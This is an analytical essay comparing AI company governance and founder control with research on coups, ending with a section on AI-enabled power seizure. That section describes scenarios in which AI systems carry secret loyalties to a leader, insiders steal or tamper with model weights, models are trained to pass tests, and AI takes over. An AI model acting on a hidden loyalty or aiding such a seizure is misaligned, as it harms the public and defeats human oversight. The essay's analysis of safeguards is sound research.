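Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after the dispute and gave up the position in July 2024. Later that year OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It changed the plan after objections from former employees and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The final version took effect in October 2025. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

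The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special rights rather than the size of its stake. It appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to a copy of OpenAI's description of its structure on the Longterm Wiki. The board, in turn, can dismiss Altman.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, points out that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but not the sole right to remove them. Shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would choose the replacement. The campaign also reports that the Foundation can halt the release of a model on safety or security grounds.

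One weakness is that the two boards consist largely of the same people, so if the Foundation's directors replaced OpenAI Group's board, they would mostly be replacing themselves. Delaware's attorney general required at least two Foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board. That gives the Foundation some independence, but two directors cannot outvote the rest.

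Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board after the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince are joining both boards, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is joining the Foundation's board.

The attorneys general are a new source of outside pressure, since OpenAI made commitments to them in return for their approval. But a commentator told Fortune (2026) that the company might ask them to modify the agreement if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

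The new structure does little to reduce the pressures that defeated the board when it tried to remove the chief executive in 2023. Employees can still leave, and Microsoft is still a large shareholder with rights to OpenAI's technology. A future board might do better if it explained its reasons and had a successor the staff accepted, but the charter cannot guarantee either.

### Six questions about a company

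The personalism index scores dictators on their control of the security forces, the ruling party and appointments. Six similar questions can be asked about the people who lead an AI company:

1. Do they control who sits on the board?
2. Can anyone remove them against their will?
3. Do they personally control security and access to model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model?
4. Do they give senior posts for loyalty rather than ability?
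5. Has the board ever overruled them on a major decision?
6. Have they gained formal power since they took charge?

The table answers these questions as of December 2026. It is an illustration, not a validated measure.

| Company and leaders | 1. Board seats | 2. Removal | 3. Security and weights | 4. Loyalty | 5. Overruled | 6. More formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | No | Yes, by the board | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but the board reversed itself within days | No |
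| Anthropic (seven co-founders) | A minority of seats | Yes, by the board, if the trust's directors have a majority and agree | Unknown | Unknown | No known case | Yes, 50.1% of general votes in 2026 |
| Google (Page and Brin) | Yes, if they agree | Not if they vote together | Unknown | Unknown | No known case | Yes, through non-voting shares in 2014 |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Yes | By the board, but he could replace it | Unknown | Unknown | No known case | He tried in 2016 and gave up in 2017 |
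| xAI (Musk) | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown | No known case | Yes, the SpaceX removal rule |
| Microsoft (Nadella, not a founder) | No | Yes, by the board | Unknown | Unknown | No known case | Yes, he became chairman in 2021 |
| DeepSeek (Liang) | Probably | Not by other shareholders, as far as is known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The unknown answers leave a large gap because four of the eight items in the original index concern the security forces, whose nearest equivalents in a company are security staff and access to model weights. Companies describe their share classes in detail because securities law requires it, but they do not publish a list of who can copy or alter an unreleased model. OpenAI's Foundation can stop a release, but that does not mean it controls who has access beforehand. DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, so the question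 of who has access matters mainly for its unreleased ones.

Loyalty is just as hard to judge from outside. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister, but she is also a co-founder and a former OpenAI executive. A researcher rating the company would need to know whom it passed over for senior posts and why.

Adding up the "yes" answers would give a misleading score. The original index weights questions by how informative they are, but seven companies are far too few to do that here, and a question with the same answer for all seven doesn't distinguish them. The questions also overlap, since a founder who controls the board is usually hard to remove. Nobody has tested whether independent coders would agree on the answers.

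"No known case" is especially ambiguous. A board may never have overruled a founder because it agreed with him, he backed down in private, or it had no power to resist. Boards rarely make their disputes public. In 2013, Microsoft's directors reportedly rejected chief executive Steve Ballmer's first plan to buy Nokia's phone business, but the public learned of this only from later press reports.

### Strong founder control and rules that fail

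OpenAI depends more on one person than the table may suggest. Altman is formally easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg, and he is the only one of the three whose board has tried to remove him, but he was back within five days.

Musk's control of SpaceX rests on legally enforceable voting rights, which he would keep even if most of the staff wanted him gone. Altman's control was strong that week in 2023, but it may be less durable than Musk's because it depended on what employees and Microsoft were willing to do for him. Their willingness could change after a scandal, a better job offer or a quarrel with Microsoft.

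Voting control also has limits, because a founder who keeps his position through it still cannot make anyone work for him. Most of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by the spring of 2026.

A researcher can learn a good deal about who would win a dispute at SpaceX by reading the company's rules, which favour the founder. The same method would have led to the wrong prediction at OpenAI in October 2023, because the rules there favoured the board. A better forecast would have required knowing how many employees would leave, whether Microsoft would hire them, and whether the directors had a replacement chief executive the staff would accept.

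Anthropic's rules divide power between the founders and the trust, and no public dispute has tested them. Employees' loyalties matter there, as they did at OpenAI, where staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees may be able to help overrule the trust by voting.

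## Whether the findings on coups apply to AI companies

An AI company with a dominant founder or a weak board may look like a coup-prone government without sharing its dangers. Anyone who wants to infer the danger from the resemblance needs an argument along these lines:

1. Some AI companies resemble personalist or mixed regimes.
2. The features they share with those regimes are the ones that cause coups.
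3. Those features work the same way in a company as in a state.
4. Such companies are therefore more exposed to insider seizure, an attempt by people inside an AI company to take control of it or its models outside its lawful rules.

Whether the argument works also depends on which event people have in mind when they talk about a coup in a company.

### Three events that people call coups

Many journalists used the word "coup" for the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, which was lawful. Others use it for a company leader who takes over a country with the help of AI. The table separates these events from insider seizure.

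| Event | Closest political event | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A board lawfully removes the chief executive | A ruling party replaces its leader at a committee meeting | Studies of founders and chief executives |
| Staff or executives unlawfully take control of the company or its models | A coup attempt | Theories of why plotters act and why others follow them |
| A leader uses the company's AI to take power over others | A self-coup | Research on self-coups and personalist rule |

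The frequency of coups can't be used to estimate how often boards dismiss chief executives, because a lawful removal is not a coup. Coup theory can still help explain why a dismissal fails. For example, Geddes's coordination game helps explain why the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive failed.

Insider seizure is closer to a coup attempt, but a coup always targets the leader, while an employee who secretly copies an unreleased model may not want the chief executive's job. Standard coup datasets contain no equivalent cases because they include only open attempts to remove someone from office.

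A leader who misuses the company's AI is like a leader who stages a self-coup, because both hold office lawfully and use its powers to escape the limits on it. The comparison is weaker if the company's leader targets a national government. A chief executive is outside the state, so Powell and Thyne would not count the overthrow of a president as a coup unless soldiers or officials took part.

A rule that protects a leader from dismissal can make one of these events less likely and another more dangerous. Nobody can dismiss Elon Musk from SpaceX against his will, so a lawful removal is almost impossible there, but the board could also do little if he misused the company's AI.

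### How far the resemblance goes

Meta and SpaceX resemble personalist regimes in one important way, because each founder can choose most of the people who are supposed to supervise him. But outsiders know almost nothing about who controls the companies' security staff and model weights, which are the corporate equivalent of a regime's security forces.

Some items in the personalism index also mean less in a company. A dictator who personally chooses all the senior officials has usually taken that power from a party or from other officers, whereas choosing senior managers is an ordinary part of a chief executive's job. Nearly every company would get a "yes" on that item, so the item would not help identify the companies that a founder dominates.

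The comparison with mixed regimes is weaker still. In 2023, OpenAI's board had full legal authority but its chief executive had far more support, and some mixed regimes have a similar gap between formal rules and real power. However, the most dangerous mixed regimes in Goldstone and colleagues' model were partial democracies in which hostile blocs fought over the state through national politics. A company has no comparable public contest for office. Shareholders' voting power depends on their shares, and most can sell if they dislike the result.

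The premise that the shared features cause coups is also doubtful. Personalist regimes seem to have more coups than party-based ones, but researchers have not shown that personal rule is the reason. The more reliable predictors, such as government crises and weak growth, are not features of founder control.

Research on shifts of power within dictatorships is evidence against the argument's conclusion. As a dictator takes over appointments and the security forces, his senior allies find it harder to replace him. If companies work the same way, a founder with a majority of the votes should face fewer challenges from colleagues than a chief executive the board can dismiss. The greater worry at the founder's company would be what the founder might do when nobody can refuse an order.

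### What happens to founders in ordinary companies

There are too few AI companies for a statistical study, but business researchers have followed thousands of other firms. These researchers study lawful changes of leadership, so their results apply to dismissals but not to seizures of control by insiders.

*The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman 2008) describes a choice between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give up more shares to attract investors and staff tend to build more valuable companies, but they often lose the top job to a professional manager. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman 2017) tested this on 6,130 American start-ups. Companies were significantly less valuable when the founder still controlled the board or was chief executive than when the founder had given up control. This doesn't prove that founder control lowers a company's value, since investors may push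 hardest for control of the companies they think most promising.

In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) tried harder to separate cause from effect. They collected data on 11,929 start-ups that had raised venture capital, which is money from investors who specialise in young companies. About 15 per cent had replaced at least one founder, and almost 40 per cent of the replaced founders seem to have stayed on in another role.

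In the raw data, companies that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or be sold. But investors may replace a founder because the company is already failing. Ewens and Marx therefore used legal changes in fourteen American states that made it easier or harder to enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. Where enforcement became stricter, investors had fewer experienced managers to choose from and replaced fewer founders, for a reason unrelated to how any particular start-up was doing.

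Ewens and Marx used only the differences that these legal changes produced, and found that replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit seemed larger when the founder left the company altogether.

Chen and Thompson (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found more mixed results among 4,172 Danish start-ups. Firms that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. They argue that replacement is most common at the worst and the best companies, where the founder's ability is furthest from what the business needs.

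These studies suggest that removing a founder is fairly normal and can be good for a company. But most start-ups give their founders much less protection than Meta or SpaceX does. Listed companies whose insiders hold shares with extra votes are a closer comparison.

*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) examined 79 venture-backed companies with extra-vote shares that went public in the United States between 2002 and 2020. It matched each one with two companies of similar size, age and industry that had no such shares, and followed all of them to July 2025.

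| Measure | Companies with extra-vote shares | Matched companies without them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 79 | 158 |
| Chief executive's average share of the votes at listing | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| Median time until the chief executive left | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Chief executive left because of a sale, liquidation or delisting | 16% | 32% |
| Chief executive resigned or the board replaced them | 38% | 39% |
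| Yearly chance of a resignation or replacement | 7.0% | 7.6% |

Chief executives lasted longer at companies with extra-vote shares, almost entirely because other firms bought those companies less often. Resignations and replacements were about equally common at companies with and without these shares. A takeover by another firm has no close parallel in research on coups.

Poor results put chief executives at risk in both groups. The estimated yearly chance of losing the job was 4 or 5 per cent after the best stock market returns and 18 or 19 per cent after the worst. To estimate how many departures poor results caused, Aran and colleagues used a method from the economists Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen. It assumes that no chief executive leaves because of poor results when results are excellent. If x is the chance of leaving for other reasons and y the chance of leaving because of poor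 results, then

total chance of leaving = x + y − xy

With x at 4 per cent and the total after the worst results at 18 per cent, y is about 15 per cent.

By this method, poor results caused 66 per cent of departures at companies with extra-vote shares and 59 per cent at the others. Jenter and Lewellen's own figures, for other public companies, were between 38 and 57 per cent. The gap between the 66 and 59 per cent figures is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 46 points lower to 56 points higher. Aran and colleagues therefore found no sign that extra votes protect a failing chief executive, but their data could not rule out a large effect.

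By contrast, the older study *What's in a vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) reports that companies with extra-vote shares changed chief executives less often. Aran and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant and that the companies went public in the 1990s, when few such companies had venture capital backing.

Only 11 of the 79 chief executives in the newer study had a majority of the votes when their company went public. The group's average is therefore weak evidence about Mark Zuckerberg or Musk. It is more relevant to founders with a large minority of the votes, such as Logan Green and John Zimmer of the taxi company Lyft. They held about 48 per cent between them in 2019, when a council of institutional investors warned that they would rule like monarchs. Green stepped down as chief executive four years later.

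Chief executives can also keep power after losing the job. Of the 31 chief executives at companies with extra-vote shares who resigned, were ill or lost the job to a replacement, 16 became chair of the board and 4 later returned as chief executive. On average, they still held 36 per cent of the votes when they left.

The yearly rate of resignations and replacements, between 7 and 8 per cent, happens to be close to the rate of coup attempts against personalist regimes. But coup attempts are made outside the rules, whereas frequent lawful removals may show that a company's rules work.

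### Courts, resignations and copied models

Coup plotters who defeat the army and police have nobody left in the country to stop them. In a company, the courts and police are outside the dispute, so if a group of executives forged a board resolution and locked out the chief executive, the rightful directors could ask a judge to restore control. The plotters might hold the offices for seven days, long enough to count as a success in the coup data, and still lose them later.

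Employees can also resign, usually at much less risk than a soldier who deserts. Under the payoff rule, plotters with a good alternative need a higher chance of success before they act. If success is worth 10 and failure −10, a job elsewhere worth 6 would raise the required chance from 0.5 to 0.8.

But the people who resign may be the ones most likely to object to misconduct, and the leader can then fill their posts with supporters. A series of resignations could change a company's staff much as a purge changes an army.

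AI companies also have no armed force, which weakens the analogy further. An employee who backs the losing side usually risks a job and some shares, not prison or death. Plotters therefore cannot frighten most of their colleagues into silence, although they may persuade them that resistance is useless.

Other features of an AI company make seizing control more tempting. A very capable unreleased model could be worth more to plotters than the chief executive's salary or title, just as oil makes a state more valuable to those who seize it. A model is also easier to steal than an oilfield. Even if a court reinstated the rightful chief executive, it could not ensure that every stolen copy of the model was deleted.

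Coup plotters hide at first but must eventually announce themselves, because other officers have to know whom to obey. Someone who copies or tampers with an AI company's model may never have to do so, and researchers who looked only for public power struggles would miss such cases.

Uncertain succession seems to have similar effects in companies and states. OpenAI had two interim chief executives within three days of dismissing Altman. Employees who might have accepted a new leader had no settled successor to follow, much as officers hesitate when they don't know who will win.

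Nobody can measure the net effect of these differences and similarities, because the base rate of insider seizure is unknown. Suppose researchers had followed seven AI companies for five years each. Even if the true risk were 8 per cent a year for each company, twice the average rate of coup attempts against governments, they would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding no cases.

Comparing different kinds of company would need much more data. If founder control doubled the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent, a study would need about 2,300 company-years of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Collecting that much data from seven companies would take more than 600 years.

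### Seizing power with few accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt it.

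Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed only the leader, the leader could ignore the refusals.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. An institution might openly install AI systems that put its leader's orders first. People inside an AI company might give its systems a loyalty hidden from customers and governments. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. These methods could reinforce one another. For example, someone with exclusive access to a powerful system could use it to hide loyalties in later ones.

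*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use unreleased models, describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. It also warns that a company could gain power over a government without planning to, if the government came to depend on the company's AI for critical operations.

Davidson explained the link with ordinary coups in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research. He drew on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose account of coups resembles Geddes's coordination game. A tenth of the army can win if the rest do nothing. By the same reasoning, plotters would need only some military AI systems to be loyal to them, as long as the rest did not intervene.

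Governing after a coup usually takes much wider cooperation than carrying it out. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread through society. AI that could replace uncooperative workers and officials would make that kind of resistance less effective.

If Davidson and colleagues are right, past coup rates could greatly understate the danger, because all the plotters in the data needed human supporters. The analogy with coups is least reliable in the scenario that worries Davidson and colleagues most, where plotters can act without such supporters.

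A company leader would not necessarily find it easier than a president would to seize power using AI. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that companies have the easiest access to powerful models but would have to hide what they were doing. A president could give orders openly and claim legal authority for them. If a model were trained to be secretly loyal to a company leader, a new test might expose that loyalty years later. Armed forces also use many specialised systems and check them for foreign interference, so controlling one general-purpose model might not give the leader control of the weapons.

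Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that they might have much weaker systems, or might lack the authority to install them in the army or government. The company scenario therefore depends heavily on how far one company leads everyone else, including the government.

Filan also argued that a leader who can give an AI a hidden loyalty should worry that it has another loyalty, hidden from him. The heads of AI companies already live well, so they have a lot to lose. Suppose success is worth 20 to such a leader, failure −30 and the status quo 8. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 76 per cent. If the plan would work 80 per cent of the time with a loyal AI, but the leader is only 95 per cent sure of its loyalty, the chance drops to 76 per cent and the attempt is no longer worthwhile.

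Davidson was not convinced, because a company might already trust its own tests enough to release the model, and training the model to serve one person would not obviously make it more likely to betray that person. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to spread the AI through society faster than planned. He also accepted that a leader who took the risk of betrayal seriously might hesitate, though this would not protect the public from leaders who do not share Filan's worry.

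Readers of a summary that Davidson and colleagues published on the LessWrong forum raised other objections. One feared hackers as much as company leaders, because an outsider who impersonated a trusted employee or altered the training code could achieve the same result. Another warned that political leaders who feared a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI companies. This warning has some historical support, since dictators often respond to coup risk by appointing allies to key positions.

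A third objection was that preventing a takeover by people could make a takeover by AI more likely. The objector argued that if rule by a small group would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, preventing it might do more harm than good. Others pointed out that many precautions reduce both risks, such as checking models for hidden goals and protecting them from tampering. They agreed that some measures might reduce one risk and increase the other, so each measure needs its own assessment.

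In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. It says the more immediate danger is that a private company decides who may use these capabilities and who can defend against them.

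Mythos is good evidence that AI can reduce the labour and skill needed for a cyberattack. It is much weaker evidence that AI can help someone seize power, because plotters who disable a government's computers still have to either replace soldiers and officials or get them to obey. The concern about access does not depend on anyone plotting a coup, and Project Glasswing has already shown that a company can decide who gets access.

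### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The evidence on coups gives some support for a board that the leader cannot appoint or dismiss. Independent party committees are associated with fewer reshuffling coup attempts, and such a board could similarly give senior insiders a lawful alternative to a power struggle.

An independent board would probably do less to protect against lower-level employees. An engineer with access to model weights and a grievance against the company is more like the excluded officers behind many regime-change attempts, and parties do not clearly prevent those attempts. Limits on access would be more useful against such an engineer than another independent director.

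Independent directors also need outside support, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Among the companies Aran and colleagues studied, chief executives lost their jobs more often where venture capital investors held more votes. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) also links the replacement of start-up chief executives to investors with long experience, a good reputation and close ties in the industry.

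However, giving shareholders more power is not always an improvement. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) points out that a board shareholders cannot control may keep a poor chief executive, but can also resist pressure to dismiss a good one. An AI company might face such pressure if its chief executive delayed a profitable model for safety reasons.

Research on dictatorships supports having settled succession rules, as does Mexico's long period without a successful coup. A company could decide in advance who takes over if the chief executive dies, resigns or is dismissed, and who controls access to its models in the meantime. The successor would also need to be someone the staff would accept. As in a dictatorship, a named successor may have a reason to force the leader out early, so the interim chief executive should perhaps not be a candidate for the permanent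 job.

A good succession plan can settle who is in charge, but it cannot replace an unusually important founder, and the company may still be much weaker. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found large and lasting losses. At larger start-ups, the deaths reduced sales by about 60 per cent on average. Becker and Hvide attribute the losses mainly to the entrepreneurs' personal importance, not to the disruption of changing leaders.

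Companies could imitate Mexico's fixed presidential terms by putting a time limit on founders' extra votes. In Aran and colleagues' data, 37 of the 79 companies had such a limit. Chief executives at those companies lasted a median of 4.3 years, compared with 6.6 at the rest, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The limits took effect an average of 9.6 years after listing, when most chief executives had already left. They might still matter for the few founders who would otherwise stay for decades.

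A more speculative lesson is to divide control of the most capable models. Cho found fewer coups in new democracies that had inherited a divided army, although Gassebner and colleagues found no reliable effect of any military characteristic. A company could require several teams to approve changes to a model's training or access to its weights. Davidson suggests keeping the people who train a model away from the code used to test it, so that they cannot teach the model to pass the tests. The teams would need to answer to different people. A security team that answers only to the chief executive would be more like a presidential guard and would carry the same dangers.

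Dictators tend to gain power after surviving a coup attempt, and a chief executive who survives a dismissal could do the same by replacing directors and security staff. The period after a failed dismissal would therefore be a good time for an outside investigation and a temporary freeze on changes to who controls the models. OpenAI held an outside investigation after Altman returned, but no study has tested whether such measures work in companies.

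Coup research is of almost no use for technical safeguards. A company cannot learn from it how to detect a secret loyalty, how many people should have access to an unreleased model, or how long to restrict one that is good at hacking. Answering those questions requires experiments on AI systems and security tests, and the answers may change as the systems improve.

The findings on coups also cannot show which safeguards a determined leader would leave in place. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that powerful people may remove precautions that become inconvenient. Davidson and colleagues recommend government oversight partly because a company cannot cancel it alone, but they also list heads of state among the people most likely to misuse AI. A law that let a president direct a company's most capable models would protect the country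 from the company's chief executive, but it would give the same power to someone who already commands an army.
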